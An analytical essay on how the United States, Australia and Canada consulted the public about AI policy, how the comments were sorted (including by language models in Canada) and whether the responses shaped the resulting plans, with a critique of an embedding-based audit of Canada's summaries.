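On 23 January 2025, President Trump signed an order that called for an AI Action Plan within 180 days. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy invited comments on 6 February and stopped taking them on 15 March. Tech Brew's *Everybody has opinions on Trump’s forthcoming AI Action Plan* (2025) names Paul McCartney, the governor of New York and Sam Altman of OpenAI among those who wrote or co-signed submissions.

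For several weeks, outsiders could read only the comments that commenters chose to release. By 18 March the government had received more than 8,700 comments and published none, according to IAPP's *A look at stakeholder input for the White House AI Action Plan*, while several companies and industry groups had put their own online. Early coverage therefore relied on organisations with the staff to publicise their views. The government published all 10,068 comments on 24 April, three months before it released the plan.

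The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, used a language model to extract recommendations from all the submissions and build a searchable database. According to IFP's *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025), individuals sent 9,313 submissions, or 93% of the total. About 95% of those concerned AI and copyright, and many focused on artists. IFP judged over 90% of the submissions from individuals to be extremely short, negative and without substance.

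It then looked only at organisations, analysing 721 submissions that contained 4,784 recommendations, an average of between six and seven each. Of these recommendations, 1,129 concerned infrastructure, 721 security (coincidentally the same as the number of submissions) and 605 evidence of AI's risks. A recommendation could count under several subjects.

### What counts as a substantive comment

Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) sorted the same 10,068 submissions for *The People Have Spoken*, a Harvard working paper, and discarded only 485 for lack of policy input. IFP's figure implies that over 8,300 lacked it. The counts differ because the two teams used different tests.

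In their published instructions, Carvão and colleagues told Google's Gemini model to keep any comment that presented "a substantive opinion on AI policy" and discard any that was "unserious, off-topic, or too vague". One comment that failed this test asked the government to bring some data centres to Utah. IFP does not give its criteria for discarding comments, but it looked for recommendations that an official could act on and sorted them by the government office that would have to act.

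Suppose an illustrator wrote, "These companies trained on my drawings and paid me nothing. Make them stop." Her comment would probably pass the Harvard test because it expresses an opinion on AI policy. IFP would find little to extract, because she doesn't say which law should change or who should enforce it. Carvão and colleagues counted concerns, while IFP counted proposals. The Harvard team even kept 463 comments that it described as having no detailed recommendations but a great deal of anger about theft from artists, lost jobs and damage to the environment.

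IFP's test suits an official who needs proposals for a plan, but it would be a bad way to find out what the respondents objected to. The choice of test also affects whether the consultation appears to have been mostly about copyright or mostly about matters such as infrastructure and standards.

However, "Data & IP" (intellectual property) was still one of the three most popular subjects among the organisations' recommendations. So even if the White House had discarded every short comment from an individual, it would still have had proposals on copyright.

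The Harvard categories also need careful interpretation. Carvão and colleagues placed 16 submissions under "Big Tech", 249 under "Small Tech" and 9,318 under "Civil Society", which includes individuals, universities and charities, but also trade associations and companies outside technology such as JPMorgan. The 45 submissions they read closely all came from organisations, so when they write that civil society wants audits for bias, they are describing groups with policy staff. It would be wrong to attribute that demand to 9,000 people who had mostly written about copyright. They also call the whole collection a representative snapshot of American opinion, but it cannot be representative because the respondents were self-selected.

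### What the developers asked for

Most of the large developers wanted the federal government to pre-empt, or override, state AI laws. OpenAI warned that a patchwork of state rules would slow innovation and weaken American leadership. Meta also wanted pre-emption, and asked the government not to restrict exports of open model weights. Google supported pre-empting state laws on frontier models, the most capable ones, and wanted companies to publish technical reports about their models without having to reveal trade secrets. Amazon's submission stressed power lines and electricity generation.

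Anthropic wanted models tested for dangers to national security before deployment, and thought the government should require these tests if there was evidence of critical risks. It also wanted the government to tighten export controls and keep the AI Safety Institute, the Commerce Department body that tested advanced models. Like the others, it was interested in electricity, and it predicted that training a single frontier model would need about five gigawatts of power by 2027.

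IFP found that frontier developers, compared with other organisations, concentrated on infrastructure, deregulation and engagement abroad, and avoided ethics, civil rights and evidence of risks. Because there are so few frontier developers, this average does not reflect Anthropic's position on testing. The average is more representative on civil rights, since Carvão and colleagues also found that companies rarely mentioned discrimination.

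Civil society organisations wrote almost entirely about unfairness. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights described people who had lost loans, jobs or their liberty because of faulty systems, and called for legally enforceable bias audits. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for civil liberties online, asked that agencies take public comment before buying AI tools, and defended the states' attempts to deal with unfairness. Developers and civil rights groups often meant different things by "safety". Developers usually meant a technical property that engineers could test, while civil rights groups meant that people wronged by a system could find out why and get redress.

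### Comparing the comments with the plan

The White House published the 28-page plan on 23 July 2025. It has no legal force, though the president signed three binding orders to carry out parts of it. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, compared the plan with 755 comments from organisations. The table follows that comparison and adds positions on state laws from Carvão and colleagues.

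| Subject | What organisations asked for | What the plan contains |
|---|---|---|
| Education | AI in schools and universities, retraining for workers | Support for both, citing two earlier executive orders |
| Energy and data centres | A bigger, more reliable grid | The same, plus faster permits and looser environmental rules |
| NIST's risk framework | Keep it, or give NIST more power | Keep it, but delete references to misinformation, diversity and climate change |
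| State AI laws | Developers: federal pre-emption. Some civil society groups: room for states to experiment | Agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI-related funds |
| Copyright | Protection for creators; from others, flexible "fair use" | Nothing |
| Privacy | A national privacy law | Nothing on such a law |
| High-risk uses | Some form of guardrail, even from many who favoured a light touch | No guardrails, apart from some work by NIST |

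The IAPP also lists priorities that seem to have come from within the administration, chiefly its campaign against "woke AI", which few organisations had raised. It includes the measure on state laws in this group. That is debatable, since OpenAI, Google and Meta had all asked for something stronger. The White House could also have taken the idea from Congress, where a proposed moratorium on state AI laws had failed in the months between the comments and the plan.

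In *Whose Voice Counts?*, Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues (2026) made a broader comparison between the topics in the plan and those in letters from individuals, academics, companies and others. They used topic modelling, a statistical technique that finds groups of words that tend to occur together. Individuals wrote mainly about how AI affects people's lives, while the other groups were more concerned with its development. They conclude that the plan mostly reflects the private sector's concerns about security, policy and development, and reflects individuals' concerns less.

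This agrees with the IAPP's reading and is a convincing description of the plan. But two people can want opposite things on the same topic, so shared topics do not show that the White House did what companies asked. NIST's framework is on both lists, yet the plan orders deletions from it that its supporters among the commenters had not requested, as far as the IAPP's account shows. Similarly, a topic model would register "export controls" for all the recommendations on that subject in IFP's count, though most aimed to strengthen the controls or make them work better and others aimed to ease the burden on American companies.

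A bigger difficulty is that the White House had announced its aim of favouring development and competition before anyone could comment, so companies did not need to persuade it. Trump's January order had committed the government "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", and the official request for comment repeated this. NITRD, the federal office that helped to collect the comments, told the public that the plan would also ensure that "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" did not hamper private innovation.

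The administration may even have influenced the companies' submissions. Companies answering such a request, unlike an illustrator angry about her drawings, had every reason to present what they already wanted as a contribution to American dominance. OpenAI argued against state laws and Meta argued for open models, both in terms of American leadership. If companies borrowed the administration's language, the plan and the submissions would resemble each other even if officials had never read the submissions.

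The order set the plan's aim but not every measure, so comments could still have affected, for example, the choice between more money for research computing and faster permits for power stations. Nobody has shown that they did, and it would be hard to show. Commenters had no draft to respond to, so there is no earlier version to compare with the final plan, and companies could also lobby the White House in private.

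Individuals failed most clearly on copyright, which they had raised in large numbers in both 2023 and 2025. The plan contains no response to them, but Trump rejected their position when he announced the plan, saying that copyright enforcement should not go so far that it inhibits innovation. Their point therefore counts as "answered" again, this time in a speech.

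## Australia's proposed rules for high-risk AI

Between 2023 and 2025, the Australian government asked the public how to regulate AI, drafted binding rules for high-risk uses, consulted on the draft, and then chose to rely on existing laws. Officials published their reasons for the early decisions, so outsiders can trace the public's demands through to the draft rules. Officials published much less about why the government did not adopt them.

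### The 2023 discussion paper

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources published a discussion paper on 1 June 2023 and took submissions until 4 August. It asked whether Australia had the right arrangements for governing AI and outlined a risk-based approach. The paper defined high risk by effects that were "systemic, irreversible or perpetual". Its examples were robots that perform surgery and self-driving cars that make decisions in real time.

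Aaronson and Moreno, who compared this consultation with an American and a Colombian one, report that the department received 510 submissions and published 447. The consultation also included three ministerial roundtables with 64 participants, a virtual town hall with 345, and eight further roundtables, four of them online, with 140. The department released no details of who attended, so outsiders cannot tell whether the meetings reached people who would not have made a written submission.

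While the consultation was open, a royal commission reported on Robodebt, a government scheme that had unlawfully used automated tools to claim money back from welfare recipients. Aaronson and Moreno suggest that the scandal may have made Australians more willing to take part.

Of the published submissions, 161 (36%) came from individuals, 106 from firms, 66 from universities and research bodies, 65 from non-profits and 30 from trade associations. The government put the share from individuals at about 20%. Even if none of the unpublished submissions came from individuals, 161 would be 32% of all 510, so the government must have classified some submitters differently, perhaps because some academics wrote under their own names. By either count, organisations sent most of the submissions, whereas individuals sent most of the American comments on open model weights.

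### What the government took from the submissions

The Australian Government's *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Consultation, Interim Response*, published on 17 January 2024, reports that almost all submitters wanted the government to act on the harms of AI, and that they broadly agreed voluntary commitments by companies were not enough. Industry groups preferred to strengthen existing laws through amendments or official guidance, while consumer and academic groups were more likely to want new laws, or an AI act like those under way in the European Union, Canada and Korea. DailyAI's *Australia considering mandatory guardrails for “high-risk” AI* lists OpenAI and Microsoft among the supporters of voluntary regulation.

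Many submissions asked for ex-ante rules, which apply before any harm occurs. A discrimination law lets a job applicant complain after biased software has rejected her, whereas an ex-ante rule would make the developer test the software for bias before anyone used it. The government agreed that existing laws "likely do not adequately prevent AI-facilitated harms before they occur". It said that, because of these requests, it would consult on "guardrails", meaning binding requirements for testing, transparency and accountability in high-risk uses.

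The government promised only to "consider and consult on the case for and the form of" mandatory guardrails, which left it free to decide against them. Ed Husic, the industry minister, sounded more definite. iTnews' *Gov considers mandatory guardrails for AI* quotes him as saying that the government had "heard loud and clear that Australians want stronger guardrails".

Two smaller requests had quicker results. Businesses had complained that they could not navigate the competing principles and frameworks for responsible AI, so the government asked its National AI Centre to combine them into one voluntary standard. Many submissions had also asked for a permanent expert advisory body. The government set up a temporary expert group and said it might consider a permanent body in future.

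The expert group led the work on the draft rules. ADM+S's *Australian Government proposes ‘Mandatory Guardrails’ for High-Risk AI* (2024) names some of its members, including three professors from ADM+S, a national research centre on automated decision-making. The centre's 2023 submission was the basis for the government's diagram of how harms arise as an AI system is built and used. Its researchers therefore reached the government both as respondents and as appointees, and a seat on the group that drafts the rules probably gives much more influence than a submission.

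### The ten guardrails

In September 2024, the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources published proposals that included a definition of high-risk AI, ten guardrails and several options for making the guardrails law. The department described the consultation as an action arising from the interim response. The public had from 5 September to 4 October to reply, about half as long as in 2023, although a detailed legal draft takes longer to answer than a general question.

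The guardrails would have applied to developers of AI systems and to the organisations that use them, known as deployers. Abbott (2024), in *Australia Proposes Mandatory Guardrails for AI*, mentions duties to test AI models, keep humans in the loop, and let people challenge automated decisions. If software for screening job applicants had counted as high-risk, for example, its developer would have had to test it, the employer would have had to keep a person involved in its decisions, and a rejected applicant could have contested the result.

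The department proposed to define high risk by a set of principles, whereas the EU's act lists particular uses, such as recruitment and border control. Principles can cover a use that nobody has thought of yet, but a company may struggle to work out whether they apply to its product. General-purpose models formed a separate category. The law firm Sparke Helmore explains that these models pose unforeseeable risks because people can use them in contexts they weren't designed for. The Reserve Bank of Australia, the country's central bank, made no recommendations in its *Response to the Proposal Paper for Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI*, but asked for clarity on how the government would define both high-risk and general-purpose AI.

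The paper also offered three ways to make the guardrails binding. *AI Mandatory Guardrails in High-Risk Settings* (2024), a notice from the trade body APSCo, singles out the most ambitious option, a standalone Australian AI Act. The government had said in January that it might amend existing laws instead. The main disagreement of 2023, between industry groups and those who wanted new legislation, was therefore still unresolved.

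More than 300 submissions arrived, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Published responses*. Several organisations publicised theirs:

- CHOICE, a consumer group, supported mandatory guardrails and wanted laws covering the whole economy.
- Angus, Bailo and colleagues (2024), in *Safe and responsible AI in Australia*, a submission by thirteen academics, agreed with the government that current law and its enforcement were not fit for purpose.
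- The legal profession's national body called the paper "thoughtfully prepared" in the Law Council of Australia's *Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI in High-risk Settings* (2024).
- The payments industry gave general support to the risk-based framework, as AusPayNet's *Introducing mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings* (2024) records. Business was therefore not uniformly hostile.
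- HTI (2024), the Human Technology Institute in Sydney, wanted the law to build on existing enforcement and to spell out who could act against a company that broke the rules. It discussed enforcement by regulators and a new right to sue.

These few submissions cannot show how opinion divided among the other 300 or so. The OECD's entry *AI Consultation Summary* (2026) describes how officials removed personal details from the submissions, used AI tools to pick out themes, and checked the results against the originals. It does not report the findings, and the department does not appear to have published a summary of what people told it.

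The government had committed only to considering the case for legislation, but HTI began its submission by stating that the government "has committed to introducing legislation". Many readers of the draft probably thought the same.

### The National AI Plan

Tim Ayres, Husic's successor as industry minister, released the *National AI Plan* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) on 2 December 2025. In it, the government says it will "continue to build on" existing laws, which will "remain the foundation" for dealing with the risks of AI. Each regulator stays responsible for its own field. A new AI Safety Institute will test AI systems, advise regulators and ministers, and collect reports of gaps in the law. The government says it "will not hesitate to intervene" if more regulation proves necessary.

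The plan's chapter on safety does not mention the ten guardrails or either consultation. It gives reasons for relying on existing laws: they are mostly technology-neutral, regulators already know their own industries, and targeted changes can be made quickly when a new harm appears. These reasons do not explain why the government changed its mind after January 2024, when it wrote that the existing framework did not sufficiently address the risks.

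The chapter's one piece of new evidence is a Treasury review, which found that consumers have the same strong protections for AI products as for traditional ones and that consumer law needed only minor clarification. But consumer law is one of at least ten areas of law that the 2023 submissions had identified as possibly needing an update, and the government was still working on others, including privacy, copyright and healthcare. The review therefore could not have settled whether Australian law as a whole prevents harm in advance.

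Observers disagreed about whether the government had abandoned the guardrails. Johnson (2025), in *Mandatory AI guardrails put 'on hold' with the release of national plan*, writes both that the government had "dumped" them and that it was pausing work on them. Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall (2025), in *Australia’s national AI plan has just been released*, call the plan "a major reversal". Weatherall had been on the expert group that developed the guardrails, and her co-authors had both signed the academics' 2024 submission. The government seems to have dropped the guardrails rather than paused them, since the plan's safety chapter sets no date for returning to them and no test for deciding that existing laws have failed. Early in 2026 Australia still had no comprehensive AI law, according to BABL AI's *Australian Government Publishes Interim Response on AI*.

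Johnson writes that the plan gave business what it wanted, with some concessions to unions, which had demanded a central place for workers. The plan does match what industry groups asked for in 2023. BABL AI's *Australian Government Wants Responses on Proposals for Mandatory AI Guardrails* reports that business groups and the Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, opposed a European-style approach in 2025. Consumer advocates, academics and HTI disagreed with them.

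There is little evidence that the lobbying caused the reversal. A new minister had taken over, and the government had become keen to attract investment. The plan cites company announcements that could bring more than A$100 billion into Australian data centres, and promises investors confidence and certainty. Either change could have led the government to avoid new obligations without any fresh pressure from industry. Companies may also have given their views on regulation while discussing those investments, which would make the effect of lobbying hard to separate from that of the government's interest in investment.

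### Aaronson and Moreno's verdict

Aaronson and Moreno concluded that Australia, Colombia and the United States had all failed to respond to their citizens. They asked the same five questions about each country: how and when the government consulted, what background material it supplied, whether it tried to reach a broad public, who replied, and whether it showed that it had used the replies. They then placed each country on the IAP2 spectrum of public participation, to which they had added two levels, "acknowledge" and "responsive", between "consult" and "involve". All three countries reached "acknowledge" but not "responsive".

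They chose these countries partly because their governments publish the comments they receive. The sample therefore leans towards relatively open governments, and a study of more secretive ones might have led to harsher conclusions.

Colombia's consultation was the weakest. The science ministry released a draft roadmap for the ethical and sustainable adoption of AI on 27 January 2024 and took comments through an online form for nine days, from 29 January to 6 February. It did not attach the draft to its announcement, and one respondent complained that the draft was hard to find. A social media post inviting comments went out on 1 February, five days before the consultation closed. The ministry received 73 responses, 42 from academia and only three from civil society organisations.

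The final roadmap came out six days after the consultation closed. In it, the ministry said that citizens' comments had improved the text, and it later told Aaronson and Moreno by email that its staff had carefully analysed the comments and incorporated relevant ones. But Aaronson and Moreno found that the final version kept the draft's structure and content and did not mark any changes. The ministry could have supported its claim by pointing to a passage that had changed.

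The verdict on Australia is less convincing. Aaronson and Moreno themselves report that the government linked public concerns to particular measures and created the expert group in response to submissions. Their timeline for Australia ends with the interim response of January 2024 and omits the proposals paper that followed eight months later, although they were still gathering evidence in 2025. Placing each demand from 2023 on the four-step scale gives a more mixed result.

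| Demand in 2023 | What the government did | Step reached |
|---|---|---|
| Binding duties for high-risk AI | Accepted the case for preventive rules and drafted ten guardrails, then relied on existing laws | Answered in 2024; no binding duties followed |
| A permanent expert body | Set up a temporary group and left a permanent one for later | Changed the decision, in part |
| One practical standard for business | Published a voluntary standard in September 2024 | Probably changed the decision |
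| Bans on uses such as social scoring | Listed the suggestion without accepting or rejecting it | Acknowledged |
| Stronger existing laws instead of a new act | Adopted this approach in December 2025 | Possibly changed the decision |

The record from the submissions to the draft is unusually clear on binding duties. The government noted that submissions had called for them, gave this as a reason for consulting further, and published a draft built on the same ideas. This is good evidence that the government responded to the submissions, but weaker evidence that they changed its plans, because the 2023 discussion paper had already outlined a risk-based approach and the EU was about to adopt one. If the government already expected to regulate, it might have published much the same draft even if fewer submissions had called for binding duties.

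Aaronson and Moreno's conclusion fits the 2024 consultation much better, though they did not examine it. According to their paper, the expert group operated until 30 September 2024, four days before public comment closed on the rules it had helped to write. More than 300 people and organisations replied to the draft. Fourteen months later the government announced a different policy. In the policy's chapter on safety, it did not explain what effect the replies had had, although IAP2 expects any organisation that consults to do so.

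## Canada's 2025 consultation, summarised by language models

In October 2025 the Canadian government asked the public how to renew its national AI strategy. The ministry running the consultation itself used language models to sort the answers, and drafted its official summary from the results. Outside researchers, not the government, had used language models to sort the comments on the American AI Action Plan. The ministry also published the raw answers, so outsiders could check the summary against them.

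### The thirty-day "sprint"

Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the federal industry ministry, put 26 questions online from 1 to 31 October. According to ISED's *Engagements on Canada’s Next AI Strategy* (2026), over 11,300 respondents sent more than 64,600 answers, making this the largest consultation in the ministry's history. Respondents answered fewer than six questions each on average. About 83% wrote as individuals and the rest for organisations.

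Most of the questions were about growth. Four were about building up Canadian AI companies, including "What supports would make our champions own the podium?" Three were about safety and trust, the first of which asked how Canada could build public trust in AI. No question asked whether the government should encourage people to use AI at all, so respondents who opposed this had to say so in reply to a question about something else.

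Evan Solomon, the minister for AI, also appointed a task force of 28 people from business, universities, think tanks and non-profits, who wrote 32 reports. Teresa Scassa argues in *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation* that the public's one-month deadline favours those with time and resources over small charities and people with full workloads. The task force was also supposed to finish within a month, but its reports did not come out until February, while the public got no extension. Black scholars objected that nobody on the task force came from Canada's Black communities, and the government hurriedly added a law student.

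Some critics refused to take part. The Centre for Free Expression's *CFE joins call for Carney government to implement better consultation* (2025) describes an open letter from about 40 organisations and more than 120 individuals. The signatories wanted a deadline of 2 February 2026, a rewritten survey and a more representative task force. Citizen Lab (2025), a Toronto research group whose director signed the letter, quotes its description of the consultation as a "facade for manufacturing consent for a harmful preordained agenda". Other critics, such as OpenMedia in its *AI Strategy Consultation 30 Day National Sprint submission*, disliked the format but answered anyway.

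The letter's organisers then held their own People's Consultation on AI, from January to 23 March 2026. It drew 65 submissions, according to Future of Good's *People’s Consultation on AI attracts 65 submissions to feds* (2026). Twelve came from "micro-consultations", in which local groups discussed AI and wrote up their views. The organisers sent all the submissions to the prime minister, so the consultation's findings are the themes that recur across them. Marita (2026), who belonged to one of the local groups, read some of the other submissions and found that governance, regulation, the environment, privacy and copyright came up repeatedly. Some demands were more specific. The Canadian Muslim Lawyers Association wanted mandatory human rights assessments of AI systems in the public sector, and one micro-consultation suggested taxing corporations that benefit from AI. A parents' group in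 Vancouver objected that public debate treats AI as inevitable.

The organisers told the prime minister that these people had stayed out of the October consultation, partly in protest and partly because they lacked the capacity to respond. The official data was therefore already missing the views of some of the government's most committed critics before language models summarised it.

### How the ministry sorted the answers

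The ministry first ran the answers through SimpleSurvey, a commercial tool that picks out keywords, topics and sentiment. It then built what it calls a classification pipeline from four language models: Cohere's Command A, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano, Anthropic's Claude Haiku and Google's Gemini Flash. The models cleaned the answers and sorted them into themes and subthemes. Staff used the output to draft the report, paraphrasing some of it and copying some directly. The federal government had used a language model for this kind of work before. Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Consultations on the AI Strategy for the Federal Public Service* acknowledges the use of Microsoft Copilot to help compile responses from 2024.

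ISED reports that people reviewed the work at several stages, that outside researchers advised on the method, and that the pipeline put at least 90% of responses in the right category. It describes the analysis as thorough, unbiased and months faster than traditional methods. But BetaKit's *Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation* points out that the ministry did not disclose its prompts or explain how it measured success.

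If 90% of 64,600 answers were in the right category, as many as 6,460 could be in the wrong one. These errors would matter little if they were scattered at random, but more if they fell mostly on unusual answers, which are harder to fit into a list of common themes. The 90% figure also covers only the sorting, and a model that sorts every answer correctly can still summarise them misleadingly.

The official summary reports what "respondents" or "many" wanted but gives almost no numbers for opinions, so a reader can't tell whether 500 people held a view or 5,000. BetaKit's *We ran the numbers on Canada's AI consultation* reports a search of the raw data using lists of keywords, which found language about economic benefits in 35.6% of entries and about harms in 34.6%. Environmental harm came up in 27% and productivity in 21%. This method is rough, because someone who thinks Canada worries too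 much about ethics also uses the word "ethics". But the results suggest that harms were about as prominent as growth, even though the questions were mostly about growth.

The law professor Michael Geist tested the other half of the report, which summarises the task force's advice, contained in 32 reports. He put those reports through ChatGPT and Perplexity and compared the results with the official version. In *An Illusion of Consensus*, Geist (2026) argues that the ministry softened the advice until disagreements disappeared. Some experts had wanted regulation quickly, and others had warned that broad rules would slow deployment and put Canadian firms at a disadvantage, but the official summary presents trust and safety as common ground.

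Geist was comparing one machine summary with another, and he asked specifically for areas of disagreement, which makes a model likely to find some. But a reporter who read all 348 pages for BetaKit's *We read every submission from Canada’s AI task force* also found that the advice varied widely and sometimes conflicted.

### Mahajan's audit

In April 2026 Sachit Mahajan, a computational social scientist at ETH Zurich, published a way to measure how well a summary represents the people whose views it summarises. *Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation* (Mahajan, 2026) applies this method to two of the eight subjects, "education and skills" and "safe AI and public trust". The official summary of each is six sentences long.

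He used an embedding model, which turns a text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Cosine similarity compares two such lists. It is 1 when they point in the same direction and close to 0 when the texts have little in common. A respondent's coverage is the highest similarity between their text and any one of the six sentences:

c(i) = maxⱼ cos(eᵢ, sⱼ)

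Here eᵢ is the embedding of respondent i's text and sⱼ is the embedding of summary sentence j. Respondents count as excluded if their coverage is more than one standard deviation below the average.

Suppose three people replied and the summary has two sentences, "Trust depends on transparency" (A) and "Respondents want public education about AI" (B). The similarities in this example are invented.

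| Reply | Similarity to A | Similarity to B | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Companies must publish how their systems work." | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| "Teach every child about AI." | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| "I trust neither the companies nor their watchdogs." | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

The average coverage is 0.50 and the standard deviation is about 0.22, so the threshold is 0.28. The third person, at 0.20, counts as excluded.

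To assess the official summaries, Mahajan drew six respondents at random, treated their texts as the summary, and recalculated everyone's coverage. He did this 2,000 times. By this measure, the random texts represented the public better on average than the ministry's summaries did. On education, average coverage was 0.514 with the official summary and 0.565 with the random texts, so the official summary scored 9.1% lower. On trust, the figures were 0.533 and 0.579, a difference of 8.0%.

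He found that 16.9% of respondents were excluded on education and 15.3% on trust. He also grouped the texts by similarity, and the excluded respondents were concentrated in a few groups. A language model named the groups below after reading the ten most typical texts in each.

| Subject | Group | Respondents | Excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | Distrust in technology and oversight | 193 | 88.1% |
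| Trust | Trust through transparency and regulation | 251 | 50.2% |
| Trust | Rejection of AI and its implications | 321 | 33.0% |
| Trust | Building public trust in AI | 503 | 0.0% |
| Education | Critique of educational technology | 173 | 78.6% |
| Education | Opposition to AI in society | 387 | 40.3% |
| Education | Scepticism towards AI in education | 304 | 0.7% |
| Education | Workforce skills for the digital economy | 335 | 0.0% |

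Mahajan concludes that the summaries left out dissent and produced a "manufactured consensus". He says he is not criticising Canada's initiative, which he considers unusually ambitious and transparent. He adds that consultations with fewer resources and no way to measure such gaps are likely to have larger ones.

### How far the audit can be trusted

The overall exclusion rates provide very little information. In any bell-shaped distribution, about 16% of cases lie more than one standard deviation below the average, and Mahajan found 16.9% and 15.3%. A much better summary would have produced similar figures. If the ministry in the invented example rewrote its two sentences and raised everybody's coverage by 0.20, the threshold would also rise, to 0.48, and the third person, now at 0.40, would still count as excluded.

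The comparison with random texts avoids this problem but has others. Respondents' texts may resemble one another in style, since people answering the same form write in the first person and echo its questions, while an official summary is impersonal. Each respondent's text also combined up to three answers and could cover several subjects, whereas a summary sentence usually covers one. Six whole responses could therefore score higher than six sentences without representing opinion any better. Mahajan's methods include a reworded version of the official summary to separate vocabulary from content, but his results section gives no figures for it. The gap is also only about two standard deviations of the random draws. Chance would normally produce a gap that large about once in fifty tries, but he reports odds below one in a thousand.

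A deeper problem is that two texts can be similar without agreeing. Most embedding models place "AI will improve our schools" close to "AI will not improve our schools", because the sentences share a subject and nearly all their words. A summary can therefore count as covering people whose opinion it reverses. It can also score low on coverage when it reports an opinion fairly but in more general terms. In Mahajan's example, a respondent fears that AI will destroy the teaching profession, and a summary might reasonably describe this as concern about job displacement. He therefore treats low coverage as a reason to investigate, not as proof of exclusion.

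The groups fit Mahajan's conclusion less neatly than he suggests. Almost all of the 304 people sceptical of AI in education were covered, and his totals imply that at most ten of another 415, who doubted that AI is trustworthy, were excluded. Yet half the group that wanted transparency and regulation counted as excluded from a summary that opens with the claim that public trust "hinges on transparency, accountability and robust governance". Either the group's name describes its members badly, or the measure reflects something other than their opinions, possibly the length of their responses. Mahajan found that short responses had lower coverage, and people who reject AI outright may write shorter ones.

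He also checked only the six sentences on each subject. A section of overall considerations in the same report describes the public as divided between optimism and scepticism and lists a "lack of regulation and accountability" among its main concerns. That section may represent some of the people he counts as excluded.

He is also wrong to treat the summary's low coverage of the responses as evidence of bad faith. He extracted 2,272 key phrases from the responses on education and 30 from the summary, and found that the summary reflected only 13.2% of what respondents had raised. He calls this pattern inconsistent with "good-faith compression", but even an honest summariser couldn't fit most of 2,272 phrases into 30.

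The audit's sample is also smaller than its count of 5,253 "respondents" suggests. It counts 2,392 people twice because they answered on both subjects, so it covers 2,861 individuals out of more than 11,300. Mahajan removed answers in French, one of Canada's two official languages, so the audit does not measure how well the pipeline handled them. The audit is a preprint by a single author.

The finding about the most distrustful groups holds up best. Mahajan repeated the analysis with two other embedding models, which classified between 86% and 91% of people the same way and put the same groups at a disadvantage. Those groups' texts are in some way far from the official sentences. The ministry published the data, so anyone can read the 193 responses to find out how they differ.

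Comparing the official report's section on trust with its conclusion gives firmer evidence of softening. The section on trust records demands for "strict regulation" and "penalties for non-compliance". Scassa noticed that the conclusion turns these into a "general consensus" on certification standards, independent audits and AI literacy programmes, which, without a law behind them, amount to self-regulation. She found this consensus convenient, given where the government was probably heading already. She overlooks that the conclusion keeps a call for strict liability laws, under which a company pays for harm its product causes even if it was not careless. But the conclusion drops the penalties and the strong scepticism about generative AI.

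### From the summary to "AI for All"

The government released its strategy, "AI for All", later in 2026. Its first pillar, on protecting Canadians and safeguarding democracy, has ten actions. The table compares the public's main demands on safety and rights with ISED's *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*.

| What respondents asked for | What the strategy contains | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
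| Protection of privacy | A new consumer privacy law with a fundamental right to privacy, and a continuing review of the law on the government's own use of data | Legislation promised |
| Action on misinformation and misuse | Online safety laws, legal tools against deepfakes, protection of elections | Legislation promised, in part |
| Certification based on risk | A "Canada Trusted AI Certification" programme to help people identify trustworthy products | Commitment, with no stated duty to be certified |
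| Disclosure when AI is in use | "Work on" transparency, including watermarks | Vague commitment |
| Oversight bodies | C$50 million for the Canadian AI Safety Institute to study risks and evaluate models | Commitment, with no stated power over companies |
| Independent audits | Money for standards and "quality assurance", but no duty to undergo an audit | Gone |
| Penalties and strict liability | A promise to hold those responsible for online harms accountable, but no general rule for AI | Mostly gone |
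| Consent and payment for creative work | C$50 million to help creators use AI | Gone |

The pillar's remaining actions are to work with leading AI companies on cyber and national security threats and to speed up research into fraud prevention and cyber defence.

The strategy is not a law, so it did not turn any of these demands into legislation. It promises laws on privacy and online harms, but the consultation probably had little influence on these promises, because the previous government had already introduced bills on both subjects. Those bills died when Parliament was prorogued in early 2025, as did the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which would have put duties on the makers of high-impact systems. The strategy does not propose a replacement for that Act.

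Respondents who wanted education and investment got more of what they asked for. The summary included a call for a national literacy strategy that would reach people through public libraries, among other places, and the government's AI strategy includes a National AI Literacy Initiative that will work through libraries. The government's strategy also has counterparts to proposals for public computing power, growth capital and government purchasing from Canadian firms. The task force and businesses had asked for much the same, and the ministry's own questions had pointed in that direction, so the measures can't be credited to any single group.

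The call for caution is the part of the responses most completely missing from the strategy. According to the ministry's summary, respondents warned about hype and premature deployment and urged a "cautious, evidence-based approach". The strategy aims to raise the share of businesses using AI from 12% to 60% by 2034. It acknowledges that 36% of Canadians think AI is harmful to society, 34% think it is good, and half regard it as a threat to humanity. But it treats low trust, along with low literacy, as a constraint on adoption. On that view, the government should respond to distrust with reassurance and training, whereas many respondents wanted it to change what companies may do.

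Solomon writes in the strategy's opening message that the strategy "reflects their voices, their concerns, and their ambitions". It doesn't link any measure to a consultation response or explain why it leaves out audits and penalties. The ministry's summary recorded the demands for both, so they reached "acknowledged" on the four-step scale, but no further.

### Submissions written by machines

Language models can also write the submissions that a ministry receives. ISED does not mention any check for this in its account of the pipeline. Mahajan looked for organised campaigns by removing almost identically worded texts, and dropped just two responses on each subject. That test catches copied letters but would miss a campaign that used a model to express one demand in many different ways.

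Officials are unlikely to spot such letters by reading them. In 2019 Max Weiss, a student at Harvard, used an early language model to write 1,001 comments on Idaho's plan to change its Medicaid health programme, and submitted them to a federal website. They made up more than half of the comments received. When he asked people to tell the machine's comments from human ones, they did no better than chance. He then told the officials, so that they could disregard his comments. Publicly available models in 2025 wrote far better than the one he used.

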